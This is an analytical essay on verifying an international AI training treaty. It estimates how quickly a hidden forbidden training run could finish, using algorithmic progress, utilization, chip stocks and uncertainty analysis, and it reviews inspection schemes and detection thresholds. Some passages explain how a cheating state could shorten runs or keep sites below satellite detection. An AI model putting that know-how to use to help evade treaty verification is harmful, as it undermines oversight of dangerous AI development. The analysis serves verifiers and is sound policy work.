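The highest of the main estimates comes from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett also works. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least computation that any model had used to reach each of a series of scores on a public capability index. Between 2023 and 2025, this minimum fell by a median of 16× a year, or about 60× by a weighted average. MIRI's overall guess for the following year was a 20× fall, with an 80% interval of 2–200×.

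### Why the estimates differ

Part of the difference comes from the gap between typical developers and the most efficient one. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyzed 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025, and separated progress that all developers share from the advantages of particular companies and models. Shared progress reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last periods in the data, or about 3.5 a year. But the least computation any major developer used to reach a modest score fell by a factor of 50, and by a factor of nearly 8,000 when small developers were included.

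MIRI's method follows these record-setting models, so it gives a higher number than a method that averages over the field. A verifier has some reason to care about the records, since a cheater may be able to copy the most efficient developer's techniques.

The estimates also differ in how they treat distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one. This takes much less computation than learning the same things from raw data. The 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues excludes models known to have been distilled, while MIRI includes them. MIRI argues that developers will normally use existing models to train new ones, so a measure of catching up should include the computation this saves.

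Commenters on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that newer models may do better on tests partly because developers train for those tests. They also pointed out that many newer models reason at length before answering, which raises their scores by using more computation after training instead of during it, and that the results range from 2× a year at one capability level to 30,000× at another. One commenter suspected that two models known for using a lot of computation, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had inflated the estimate. Removing both lowered the weighted average from 57× to 44× but left the median at 16×. The commenter withdrew that point but still thought the figures were too high.

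Epoch AI's estimate has risen since the 2024 study. Its newsletter article *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10× a year for all training, including the stages after pre-training, with an 80% interval of 2–50×. According to the article, the evidence is poor. For example, the 2024 study assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, and a critic has argued that correcting this could make the rate up to nine times slower.

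Which estimate suits a treaty depends on whether the dangerous capability already exists. If it does, MIRI's figures are the closest match, because the cheater is catching up. The cheater knows the capability is achievable and may be able to train on the outputs of a model that has it. If no model has the capability yet, the cheater has nothing to copy, and estimates for frontier models, roughly 3–10× a year, fit better. But then nobody knows the starting value of C either. Mertens and colleagues find that computation accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier, so a cheater trying to surpass all existing models will probably still need a very large run.

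### What the fall does to the reference case

A threefold fall turns the 163-day window into 54 days after one year, with the same 20,000 chips, the same utilization and the same availability. The table shows the window at several rates:

| Yearly fall in C | Basis | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8× | Low end, Ho and colleagues (2024) | 121 days | 90 days | 50 days |
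| 3× | Central estimate, Ho and colleagues (2024) | 94 days | 54 days | 18 days |
| 6× | Central estimate, Ho and colleagues (2025) | 66 days | 27 days | 5 days |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 51 days | 16 days | 2 days |
| 20× | MIRI's best guess, for catching up | 36 days | 8 days | Under 1 day |

The shortest windows in the table are too short, because a much smaller run can't use 20,000 chips as efficiently. A cheater would more likely use fewer chips. If the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year, a 163-day run needs about 6,700 H100s after one year and 2,200 after two, and a smaller site is easier to hide.

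Raising utilization from 40% to 100% increases throughput by a factor of 2.5. C, the computation the forbidden model needs, falls by the same factor in ten months if it declines 3× a year, and in less than five months if it declines 10× a year. A verifier that assumes the highest possible throughput can therefore still set too long a window if its estimate of C is out of date. For example, a year-old estimate of 10^26 FLOP gives a window of 58.5 days at 100% utilization and availability. If C has since fallen threefold, a cheater with quite ordinary throughput needs only 54 days.

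C is also much harder to check than utilization, which engineers can measure on a cluster of known chips in an afternoon. Nobody can measure C because it is the amount of computation needed by a model that doesn't exist yet.

### Head starts from existing models

A cheater can shorten the hidden run by starting from an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. How much this saves depends on how close the open model already is to the forbidden one. DeepSeek-V3, with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, contains only 3% of the computation in the reference run. If training could simply continue from there, the cheater would save about five days out of 163. An open model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would save half the run. (The real saving could be smaller, because the cheater would be stuck with the open model's size and design.)

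Starting from an open model saves the most computation when the model lacks only post-training, the stages that follow the main training run. DeepSeek made R1, a model that reasons before answering, by post-training DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI's article on progress cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times more training computation. If a similar step could make a harmless open model dangerous, the verifier would have to set C to the computation needed for that step alone.

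Distillation can also greatly reduce C. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took 3% of the teacher's training computation. At that ratio, the reference run would take five days. But DistilBERT is a small, old model, and distillation mainly reproduces the teacher's existing capabilities. Under the plan Barnett describes, people could keep using existing models as long as none were catastrophically dangerous, so a cheater who distilled one would mostly reproduce the capabilities of a permitted model. Distillation becomes much more dangerous if someone has already trained a forbidden model and others can use it.

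A verifier should count these savings when it sets C, because a cheater can use them from the first day. It should check which open models exist and how much more training each would need, then base C on the route to the dangerous capability that needs the least computation.

### Experiments, failed runs and later training

Developers use much more computation on a project than the final run requires. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports this for three AI companies, including the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. Before the final run, they paid for experiments at various scales and other work. If the final run were a third of the total, the reference project would need 3 × 10^26 FLOP and keep the hidden chips busy for about 490 days.

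The experiments don't lengthen the detection window, so a verifier shouldn't set it at 490 days. The cheater doesn't have to do them on the hidden chips or after the forbidden run begins. A state could run them before it signs the treaty, or afterwards at permitted data centers, as long as each one is below the legal threshold. It could also learn from other developers' published results. Experiments do lengthen the overall project, and they give the verifier more opportunities to notice it.

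There is little evidence on how much experimentation a follower can skip. MiniMax spent a larger share of its computation on final runs than the other companies, as one would expect of a company learning from the leaders, but Epoch AI found that Z.ai did not. But a follower can't skip the final run. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that even a company that instantly understood a rival's methods would need to train a new model, which might take three months.

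A training run can go wrong so badly that engineers have to start again. Such failures lengthen the average project, but a verifier can't rely on them. Suppose, for illustration, that one attempt in four fails halfway through. The average time to a finished model then rises 17%, from 163 days to 190, but three cheaters in four still finish in 163 days. Verifiers should therefore set the detection window as if no run will fail. The availability figure already accounts for smaller setbacks, in which engineers go back to a recent checkpoint.

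Some of the computation for the forbidden model comes after the main run, in post-training. MIRI believes that post-training used less than 10% as much computation as pre-training for the vast majority of the models in its data, though some, such as Grok 4, used a lot. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* says there is little data on scaling up reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, and that the method has probably become substantially more efficient.

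Post-training that takes 10% as much computation as the main run would add 16 days at the reference throughput, and could add more, since reinforcement learning often runs at low utilization. But once the main run is finished, the cheater can copy the weights to another site, where post-training would need only 2,000 chips to finish in 163 days, the same time as the main run. The verifier should therefore end the window when the main run ends, unless the dangerous capability depends on post-training so large that it also needs the main cluster.

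### Whether a treaty could slow the fall

If better methods can halve the detection window within months, a treaty that limits only chips and training runs may not work for long. Barnett argues that governments would probably need some restrictions on AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months. Ideally, these would cover only research that makes AI more capable in general.

A limit on training size might by itself slow research. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. According to Epoch AI's account of the experiments, the modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calls improvements that save more computation in larger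 runs "scale-dependent". If most progress is scale-dependent, much of the measured fall in the computation needed came from companies applying a few good ideas to ever larger models, and the fall would slow once training runs stopped growing.

Researchers may also need large runs to find and test new ideas. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports on a literature review and small-scale tests that found the largest past advances took a lot of computation to develop and validate. Under a treaty, researchers could not legally run tests above the threshold.

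There are good reasons not to rely on this. The transformer experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and the conclusions about large models come from extrapolating the trend by five orders of magnitude. The forbidden run is large, so the cheater would get the full benefit of any existing scale-dependent methods. Better data may matter more than better algorithms, and Epoch AI notes that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training computation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that a lasting limit on computation could lead researchers to develop methods that make better use of small runs, which would be the most useful kind for a cheater with few chips.

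Direct restrictions on research are also difficult to verify. Barnett suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly, but some could move to countries that don't cooperate, and states may refuse to let inspectors into classified programs. But relatively few people can advance the frontier, so others might notice if a government recruited them into a secret project. This advantage would disappear if AI systems could do the research themselves. Scher and Thiergart warn that work on training methods may be among the earlier kinds of research to be automated, which could make C fall faster than it does now.

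A partial slowdown would still be valuable. If restrictions made a threefold fall take two years instead of one, the reference window after the first year would be 94 days instead of 54. But no government has tried restrictions like these, and nobody has measured how much they would slow progress. Until someone does, a verifier should assume that C keeps falling at its current rate, and should re-estimate C at least every six months. If C falls by 10× a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the window shrinks by a factor of about three in six months.

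## Combining the ranges into one window

Utilization, availability and the computation the forbidden model needs are all uncertain, so the duration formula gives a range of windows. A verifier can combine the uncertainties in five steps:

1. Fix the number of chips and the number format, which together give the site's peak throughput.
2. Choose a range for each remaining input, and state how likely the true value is to fall inside it.
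3. Combine the ranges.
4. Read off percentiles of the result. If the 5th percentile is 52 days, there is a 5% chance that the run takes less than 52 days.
5. Calculate how much of the spread comes from each input.

The reference case fixes the chips at 20,000 H100s and the format at 16-bit arithmetic. The table gives illustrative ranges for the other inputs. The ranges for U and A roughly cover what large runs have achieved. The range for C extends a factor of three either way, which is about the error in a year-old estimate if the requirement falls threefold a year.

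| Input | Illustrative range | Middle | Factor from the middle to either end |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 30–55% | 40.6% | 1.35 |
| A | 80–97% | 88.1% | 1.10 |
| C | 0.33–3 × 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 3 |

Each range is a 90% interval, which leaves a 5% chance that the true value is below it and a 5% chance that it is above. The middle of a range is the value that differs from both ends by the same factor. For the range from 30% to 55%, the middle is 40.6%, which differs from each end by a factor of 1.35. With all three inputs at their middle values, the run takes about 164 days.

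### Why the ranges combine on a logarithmic scale

The duration formula only multiplies and divides. If U doubles, the window halves, whatever A and C are. What matters about a range is therefore the ratio between its ends, and logarithms turn ratios into distances:

ln T = ln C − ln(N × P) − ln U − ln A

On this scale, the uncertainties add or subtract. Multiplying U by a factor shifts ln T by the same amount as dividing U by that factor, but in the opposite direction.

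A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows the bell-shaped normal distribution. The university lecture notes *Lognormal Distribution* explain that products often have this shape because the logarithm of a product is a sum, and a sum of many independent quantities tends toward a bell curve. But the duration formula has only three uncertain inputs, and C is far more uncertain than the others, so the window's distribution will have roughly the shape the verifier gives C. Treating all the inputs as lognormal is an assumption that simplifies the arithmetic.

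With the range above, a lognormal distribution gives availability (A) a 1.5% chance of exceeding 100%, which is impossible. This error hardly matters because A has so little effect on the result.

### Three ways to combine them

The simplest method is a low-middle-high table. The verifier calculates the window three times, first with every input at the end of its range that favours the cheater, then with every input in the middle, and then with every input at the other end. This gives 37, 164 and 731 days. The method takes a minute and shows the full range, but it doesn't show how likely the extremes are. The 37-day figure is the stacked best case, which requires 55% utilization, 97% availability and a model that needs only a third of the expected computation, all in the same run.

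The second method changes one input at a time and leaves the others in the middle:

| Input changed | Window at the cheater's best end | Window at the cheater's worst end |
|---|---|---|
| U | 121 days | 221 days |
| A | 149 days | 180 days |
| C | 55 days | 491 days |

Saltelli and Annoni, in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010), call changing one input at a time the most popular way to test a model's sensitivity to its inputs, and prove geometrically that it is inefficient. If the ranges of three inputs form the sides of a cube, this method tests only points on three lines through the center, all of which lie inside the largest ball that fits in the cube. The ball fills 52% of the cube, but its share falls quickly as the number of inputs grows. With ten inputs, according to a short note by Saltelli, the method leaves 99.75% of the possible combinations unexplored.

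The duration formula is simple and has few inputs, so the method does less harm here than in a complicated model. It ranks the three inputs correctly, because changing U by a given factor changes the duration by the same proportion whatever the other inputs are. But the effect in days depends on the other inputs. Raising U from 30% to 55% shortens the run by 101 days if C is 10^26 FLOP, by 34 days if C is a third of that, and by 302 days if C is three times as large. The method also never tests a run with both good utilization and a small C, and it gives no percentiles.

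Monte Carlo simulation varies all the inputs at once. A computer draws a random value for each of U, A and C from their distributions, calculates the window, and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. Sorting the results from shortest to longest gives the percentiles, so the 500th shortest is the 5th percentile. With 10,000 draws, the random error in that percentile is typically a little under one day for the reference case.

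For this formula, a verifier doesn't need the simulation at all. Slob (1994), in *Uncertainty Analysis in Multiplicative Models*, points out that when the inputs multiply and are lognormal, an analyst can get the answer with a desk calculator. If the inputs are independent, the variances of their logarithms add (variance is a standard measure of spread). Since all three ranges are 90% intervals, it is enough to square the logarithm of each factor in the first table, add the squares and take the root:

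√(0.303² + 0.096² + 1.099²) = 1.144

The window's own factor is e^1.144, or 3.14. Dividing the median of 164 days by 3.14 gives a 5th percentile of 52 days, and multiplying gives a 95th percentile of 513. A Monte Carlo simulation with the same assumptions would give the same figures, apart from random error. The simulation is worth the extra work when the inputs depend on one another or their distributions don't fit the shortcut.

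The squares are 0.092 for U, 0.009 for A and 1.207 for C, so C accounts for 92% of the variance of log duration, utilization for 7% and availability for less than 1%. Even if the verifier learned that the cheater's utilization was exactly 40.6%, the 5th percentile would move only from 52 days to 54. Narrowing the range for C from a factor of three to a factor of 1.7 would move it to 87 days.

### The stacked best case compared with a percentile

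The stacked best case sets every input to its 5% extreme and gives 37 days, well below the 5th percentile of 52 days. *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) describes this effect, also known as "creeping safety". When an analyst multiplies cautious values of several independent inputs, the result is more cautious than any of them. How much more depends on the number of inputs, their relative uncertainties, and how extreme the chosen values are.

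*Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Cullen, 1994) compares two measures of compounding conservatism. The first is the ratio between the stacked estimate and the matching percentile of the combined distribution. In the reference case, the stacked cheater finishes 1.4 times as fast as the cheater at the 5th percentile. The second measure is the percentile at which the stacked estimate falls in the combined distribution. In the reference case, it falls at the 1.6th percentile, so a run would finish within 37 days in about 1 of 64 cases.

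Cullen finds that conservatism compounds greatly in some cases and much less in others. The reference case is one of the milder ones because most of the uncertainty comes from C. Once C is set to its favourable extreme, setting U and A to theirs shortens the window only a little more. If the three inputs were equally uncertain, the stacked best case would fall at about the 0.2nd percentile.

### The same calculation with a legal threshold

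So far, C has been the computation needed for a dangerous capability. Suppose instead that the verifier has to stop a run before it passes a legal limit of 10^26 FLOP. Then C is fixed, and only utilization and availability are uncertain:

| | C uncertain (dangerous capability) | C fixed (legal threshold) |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked best case | 37 days | 110 days |
| 5th percentile | 52 days | 119 days |
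| Median | 164 days | 164 days |
| 95th percentile | 513 days | 225 days |
| Share of variance from C | 92% | None |
| Share from U | 7% | 91% |
| Share from A | Under 1% | 9% |

The medians are the same, but the 5th percentile more than doubles. Utilization, previously a minor input, becomes nearly the only one that matters. Learning that the cheater's utilization was exactly 40.6% would now raise the 5th percentile by 30 days, from 119 to 149, whereas before it would have raised it by two days.

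How much the choice of utilization matters therefore depends on whether the window is measured against a legal threshold or a dangerous capability. Moving U from the middle of its range to the top shortens any window by 26%. In the capability case, that change is small compared with a possible error of a factor of three in either direction. When a legal threshold fixes C, the choice of U accounts for most of the remaining uncertainty. A verifier enforcing a legal threshold has good reason to study large training runs closely, while one trying to prevent a dangerous capability would gain more from better estimates of C.

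The number format also matters most in the legal-threshold case. If the verifier widens the range for U to 30–84% of the 16-bit peak because it can't rule out a team that combines 55% utilization with 8-bit training, the 5th percentile falls from 119 days to 78.

### When the inputs depend on one another

The shortcut assumes that knowing one input tells the verifier nothing about the others. In practice, they are connected in several ways.

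A skilled team will probably do well on both utilization and availability. If the logarithms of U and A have a correlation of 0.5, the 5th percentile with a fixed C falls from 119 days to 114. The same team may also know how to train the model with less computation. If high U is equally strongly correlated with low C, the 5th percentile in the capability case falls from 52 days to 45.

Some choices have the opposite effect. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, needs less computation but usually has lower utilization. If that pattern dominated, giving U and C a positive correlation of 0.5, the 5th percentile would be 61 days.

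Hardware can create a similar trade-off. Linking chips into larger groups can reduce communication delays, but one broken chip may then make its whole group unusable. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) simulates 15 days of failures on a cluster of H100s, using the failure rate from Meta's Llama 3 run and hardware repair times of three to five days. For 81% of the simulated time, more than 0.1% of the chips were broken. With groups of 64, a 0.1% failure level is enough to leave only 94% of the cluster usable. Larger groups could therefore raise U while reducing the number of usable chips.

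Kokolis and colleagues found that larger clusters also fail more often. With 30-second saves and five-minute restarts, availability falls from 89% at 20,000 chips to 83% at 40,000, so doubling the chips makes the run only 1.86 times as fast, even before any loss of utilization. A simulation that draws N and A separately will include some very large clusters with very high availability, which will make the shortest windows too short.

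If all three inputs were perfectly correlated in the cheater's favour, the best 5% of cases for U would also be the best 5% for A and C, and the 5th percentile would be 37 days, the same as the stacked best case. Stacking is therefore right for a verifier who assumes that a cheater good at one thing will be equally good at everything. That assumption is too strong for C, which depends partly on facts about AI that no team controls.

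Often nobody knows how the inputs depend on one another. Ferson (1996), in *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, gives an example with two lognormal inputs whose distributions are fully known. If they are independent, their product has a 6.5% chance of exceeding a chosen limit. If their dependence is unknown, the chance could be anything from zero to 25%. Ferson adds that trying different correlations doesn't reveal the whole range, because correlation describes only one simple kind of dependence. The 45-day and 61-day figures above are therefore examples rather than bounds.

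### When the distributions are invented

Published training runs suggest a rough distribution for utilization, at least for companies that train openly. There is much less evidence about C. *When input distributions are unknown*, which Ferson co-wrote, notes that analysts commonly have to make assumptions because data are sparse, and that some use a default distribution shape, such as a triangle.

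The assumed shape can matter as much as the range. Suppose the verifier treats the same ranges as hard limits and gives the computer no further information about them:

| Shape assumed for every input | 5th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, with the ranges as 90% intervals | 52 days | 164 days |
| Equal chances on a logarithmic scale, with the ranges as limits | 58 days | 164 days |
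| Equal chances on an ordinary scale, with the ranges as limits | 73 days | 259 days |

The last row gives the verifier much more time than the others, though it looks like the neutral choice. On a linear scale, most of the distance between 0.33 and 3 lies above 1, so the computer draws a C above 10^26 FLOP three times out of four. Someone who entered a range for C into a simulation without thinking about the scale would be assuming that the forbidden model probably takes more than 10^26 FLOP to train.

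Ferson argues that an analyst who knows only the limits of two inputs can infer only the limits of their product. He put such a problem to a mailing list of risk analysts. About two-thirds of the 55 who replied gave just the limits, while almost a third wanted to use probabilities, mostly by running a Monte Carlo simulation that treated all values in each range as equally likely. That simulation makes values near the middle of the product's range look more likely than values near its ends, though nothing in the problem supports this. By Ferson's standard, a verifier with only hard limits for U, A and C can conclude only that the window is between 37 and 731 days.

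This is logically sound but not much help to someone scheduling inspections. A reasonable compromise is to use distributions for the quantities that have data and ranges for the rest. With distributions for U and A and only limits for C, the 5th percentile is between 40 and 357 days, depending on C. The verifier can then argue openly about where C lies in its range, instead of having a computer average over the disagreement.

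### When the chip stock is uncertain

The procedure began by fixing N, but a verifier looking for hidden chips won't know how many there are. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (90% interval) had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. These chips wouldn't all end up in one secret training run, but the range gives an idea of how poorly outsiders can count hidden chips. It extends a factor of about 2.35 either way from its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, 681,000. The median is close to that midpoint, so a lognormal distribution fits reasonably well.

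Suppose the hidden stock of 20,000 H100s is equally uncertain, with a 90% interval of about 8,500 to 47,000. The shortcut needs one more term, the square of ln 2.35:

√(0.303² + 0.096² + 1.099² + 0.854²) = 1.427

The median stays at 164 days, while the 5th percentile falls from 52 days to 39. C now accounts for 59% of the variance, the chip stock for 36%, and utilization for less than 5%. Adding a fourth input makes stacking much more extreme, and the stacked best case drops to 16 days, at about the 0.3rd percentile.

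With C fixed at a legal threshold, the 5th percentile falls from 119 days to 66. The chip stock carries 88% of the variance and utilization only 11%. Utilization is therefore the dominant uncertainty only if the verifier knows both the size of the forbidden run and the number of chips available for it. A verifier might know both at a declared data center, where inspectors have counted the chips, but probably not at a hidden one. (These figures ignore the link between N and A, which would lengthen the shortest windows slightly.)

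The calculation can account for an aging estimate of C in a similar way, except that the median also moves. If C falls by a factor of 2.7 a year, the 5th percentile drops from 52 days to 19 after one year. Including the uncertainty in that rate lowers it only a little further, to 17 days. A verifier who widened the range for C without lowering its median would therefore still set too long a window.

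### What a published window should state

In 1984, William Ruckelshaus, then head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, asked for risk calculations to appear as "distributions of estimates and not as magic numbers" (quoted in National Research Council, *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment*, 1994). A detection window of "about four months" is a magic number if it is reported without its inputs, because it could be the 5th percentile for a legal threshold with typical throughput or the median for a smaller model with best-case throughput.

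Readers can't work out the missing inputs from the result, either. Ferson shows that ordinary Monte Carlo methods usually give wrong answers to such backward calculations. Suppose someone publishes the legal-threshold window of 119 to 225 days and the range for U, but leaves out the range for availability (A). A reader who rearranges the formula and treats the published ranges as independent will count the uncertainty in U twice. A will then seem uncertain by a factor of 1.55 either way, when the true factor is 1.10.

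The window should be stated with the time set aside for confirmation and response, because that time determines whether the window is usable. If those steps take 45 days, the time left to detect the run is 74 days at the 5th percentile for a legal threshold, seven days at the 5th percentile for a dangerous capability, and none in the stacked best case.

A published window should therefore state at least the following, shown here for the legal-threshold case:

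| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Chips | 20,000 H100s, all in place on the first day |
| Number format | 16-bit without sparsity, 989 trillion FLOP per second per chip |
| U | 30–55% of that peak, as a 90% interval |
| A | 80–97% of calendar time, as a 90% interval, with no waiting in a queue |
| Definition of C | A legal limit of 10^26 FLOP on the main training run |
| Percentile | 5th, which is 119 days (the median is 164) |
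| Time reserved for confirmation and response | 45 days |

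## What published analyses have assumed

Analysts of AI agreements rarely calculate a detection window. They more often ask how many chips to inspect, how large a cluster to ban, or how long two rivals can keep up a pause. These questions also involve throughput. Assumed throughput ranges from 40% to 100% of peak, and several analysts count chips without stating how fast they run.

### How many chips to inspect

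Shavit asks how many chips inspectors must check to catch a forbidden training run. In his scheme, each chip's built-in software stores a short fingerprint of the model weights in its memory at random moments. Inspectors pick chips at random, read the fingerprints and make the owner produce the matching training records. A single fingerprint from a forbidden run can prove a violation.

Written with the symbols of the duration formula, the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period is

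n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q) × D / T

q = N / S × (1 − e^(−f × D))

Here p is the chance of detection that the verifier wants, D is the length of a monitoring period, S is the number of chips the state owns, and f is the average number of fingerprints a chip stores per day. N is the number of chips in the forbidden run, which is C / (P × U × T) if the run never breaks down.

A chip carries evidence if it belongs to the run and stored at least one fingerprint during the period, and a randomly chosen chip does so with probability q. Inspectors who check k chips therefore find no evidence with probability (1 − q)^k. Setting this equal to 1 − p and solving for k gives the ratio of logarithms in the equation, and D / T spreads those checks over the life of the run.

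One entry in Shavit's table covers the projected run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, with utilization (U) "conservatively" set to 100%. It assumes that the state owns 100,000 chips, the run lasts a year, the monitoring period is 30 days, chips store a fingerprint every ten days on average, and the verifier wants a 90% chance of detection. The run uses 4,030 chips, or 4.0% of the stock. Each of these has a 95% chance of storing a fingerprint within 30 days, so the chance that a randomly chosen chip from the stock holds one from the run (q) is 3.8%. Inspectors therefore have to check about 59 chips a year (the printed table has 60). At 40% utilization, 23 inspections are enough.

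| Cheater's utilization | Chips in the run | Inspections a year for a 90% chance of detection | Chance of detection with 23 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4,030 | 59 | 59% |
| 55% | 7,320 | 32 | 81% |
| 40% | 10,070 | 23 | 90% |

Shavit finds that running fewer chips for longer raises a cheater's chance of escaping detection by less than 5%, because the run spans more monitoring periods and inspectors get more chances to check each chip. Higher utilization does help the cheater, because it cuts the run from 3.7 million chip-days to 1.5 million and leaves less evidence to find.

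The full-utilization assumption makes the scheme look stricter than it is. A fingerprint proves a violation only if it dates from after the run passed the legal limit, since the owner could have stopped before then. A run that barely passes the limit leaves hardly any such fingerprints, so Shavit guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the limit. He argues that smaller violations may matter little, because a model's error falls at best logarithmically as computation grows.

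A verifier who wants the stricter guarantee, at 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP itself, can run the scheme with half the limit. Inspectors would then have to check 119 chips a year if they assume full utilization, or 47 if they assume 40%. Those 47 inspections are only a few less than the 59 needed for the lenient guarantee at full utilization.

The scheme's timing is also lenient, because by default it is designed to catch a run within 30 days after the run ends, when the detection window has closed. Shavit notes that a verifier who wants to catch a run earlier can set the target at a fraction of the limit and sample chips continuously.

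Shavit's sensitivity estimate covers six run sizes and three chip stocks, all at the same utilization. The size of the chip stock affects the inspection workload most. With 10 million chips instead of 100,000, the same run requires about 6,000 inspections. For a worldwide scheme that catches runs of about 10^25 FLOP among 10 million faster chips, he estimates 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. At 40% utilization, 93 inspectors would be enough.

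### Limits on training and limits on chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It also bans clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The draft gives several reasons for such low training limits. Nobody knows how large a run has to be to produce a dangerous model, and setting the limit too high would do far more harm than setting it too low. Some models close to the frontier took only a few times 10^24 FLOP, including DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). Better algorithms and data will also make models trained at the limit more capable by the time a treaty takes effect.

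The chip limit is instead meant to bring every sizeable cluster under monitoring, so that inspectors can check what the chips are doing. Rahman (2026) writes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that the limit is also meant to make it difficult to split a forbidden run among several small clusters. Rahman, who also works at MIRI, adds that the draft bans fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) above 10^23 FLOP.

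None of these reasons depends on how fast a cheater can run its chips. But together the limits imply a detection window, which is the time the largest unmonitored cluster needs to break each rule.

| Rule | 16 H100s at full 16-bit peak | 16 H100s at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Approval required above 10^22 FLOP | 7 days | 18 days |
| Fine-tuning banned above 10^23 FLOP | 73 days | 183 days |
| Training banned above 10^24 FLOP | 2.0 years | 5.0 years |

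A small cluster can exceed the approval limit within three weeks under either utilization assumption, so a verifier can't enforce that limit through the chip count alone. Utilization matters more for the outright ban on training, because keeping a secret for five years is much harder than keeping one for two.

The draft does use a utilization figure in its chart of what past models cost to train. It assumes 50% of the 8-bit peak, which is the same speed as 100% of the 16-bit peak. Applying MIRI's assumption to the chip limit gives two years instead of five. The assumed speed is higher than the 84% of 16-bit peak that a very good team might reach by switching to 8-bit training. A figure that high makes training look cheap in a cost estimate, and would be a best case for the cheater in a treaty.

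Under some other proposals, a single small cluster would take much longer to reach the training limit. *How to Catch a GPU* lists the thresholds in two proposals from 2025 that ban training above 10^27 FLOP and also require a licence for fast clusters. Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* requires the licence above 10^17 FLOP per second, so a cluster just below that speed would need 317 years at full utilization to reach the ban. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* sets the licensing threshold ten times as high, which shortens the time to 32 years. These times are so long that utilization doesn't matter when enforcing either ban against a single unlicensed cluster.

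However, most of that margin comes from the high training limit. If the dangerous model needed only 10^24 FLOP, the same two clusters could train it in 116 and 12 days, respectively, at full utilization, and their utilization would matter a lot.

### How long a cheater would keep going

A five-year window matters only if someone would run chips for five years. Rahman puts a limit on useful run length with a formula from Epoch AI:

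longest useful run = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are yearly growth rates for hardware, software and investment, expressed as natural logarithms. If their combined growth rate is g, the amount of training achieved by a run of T years that ends on a fixed date is proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is largest when T is 1/g. A developer who starts more than 1/g years before the end date ends up with a worse model.

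For today's conditions, Rahman assumes that each year chip performance per dollar grows by 37%, training methods become 3 times as efficient, and spending grows 3.5-fold. The logarithms of these growth factors add up to 2.67, which gives a limit of 0.375 years, or about 4.5 months. By the same formula, Epoch AI's nine months would correspond to growth half as fast. Under a treaty like MIRI's, Rahman assumes annual growth of 6% for hardware, 50% for software and 3% for investment, having chosen these figures after corresponding with the people who wrote the draft. The limit then rises to 740 days.

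At full 16-bit peak, the 16-chip cluster needs 731 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, just inside the 740-day limit. At 40% utilization, it would complete only about two-fifths of that computation in 740 days. Under Rahman's assumptions, whether one such cluster is a threat depends on which utilization figure the verifier accepts.

The formula assumes that a developer who waits can buy better chips with a bigger budget. A cheater with a fixed hidden stock of chips can't, so it gains from waiting only through better methods. With hardware and investment growth set to zero, the limit becomes 332 days at today's rate of software progress and 901 days at the treaty rate. So 740 days may be too short for the cheater that a verifier most needs to plan for. But a longer run also gives whistleblowers, inspections and financial investigations more chances to expose it, as Rahman says, so the cheater has a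 reason to hurry.

The limit also sets the smallest hidden site worth looking for. For the reference run of 10^26 FLOP, with no interruptions, a cheater needs:

| Longest run the cheater would attempt | H100s at 100% utilization | H100s at 40% utilization |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 8,500 | 21,400 |
| 740 days | 1,600 | 4,000 |

*How to Catch a GPU* estimates which sites a verifier could find. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks odd on a building of its size. In one published test, a program for classifying satellite images recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. The cooling units at a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents look like those of a hospital or hotel, and a site with 100 fits in a shipping container.

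Only one cell in the table is above 10,000. A verifier who assumes today's run lengths and typical utilization would expect satellites to reveal the site. Changing either assumption puts the site below the size that satellites reliably detect. Run length matters more, since lengthening the run from 4.5 months to 740 days divides the number of chips by 5.4, while raising utilization from 40% to 100% divides it by 2.5.

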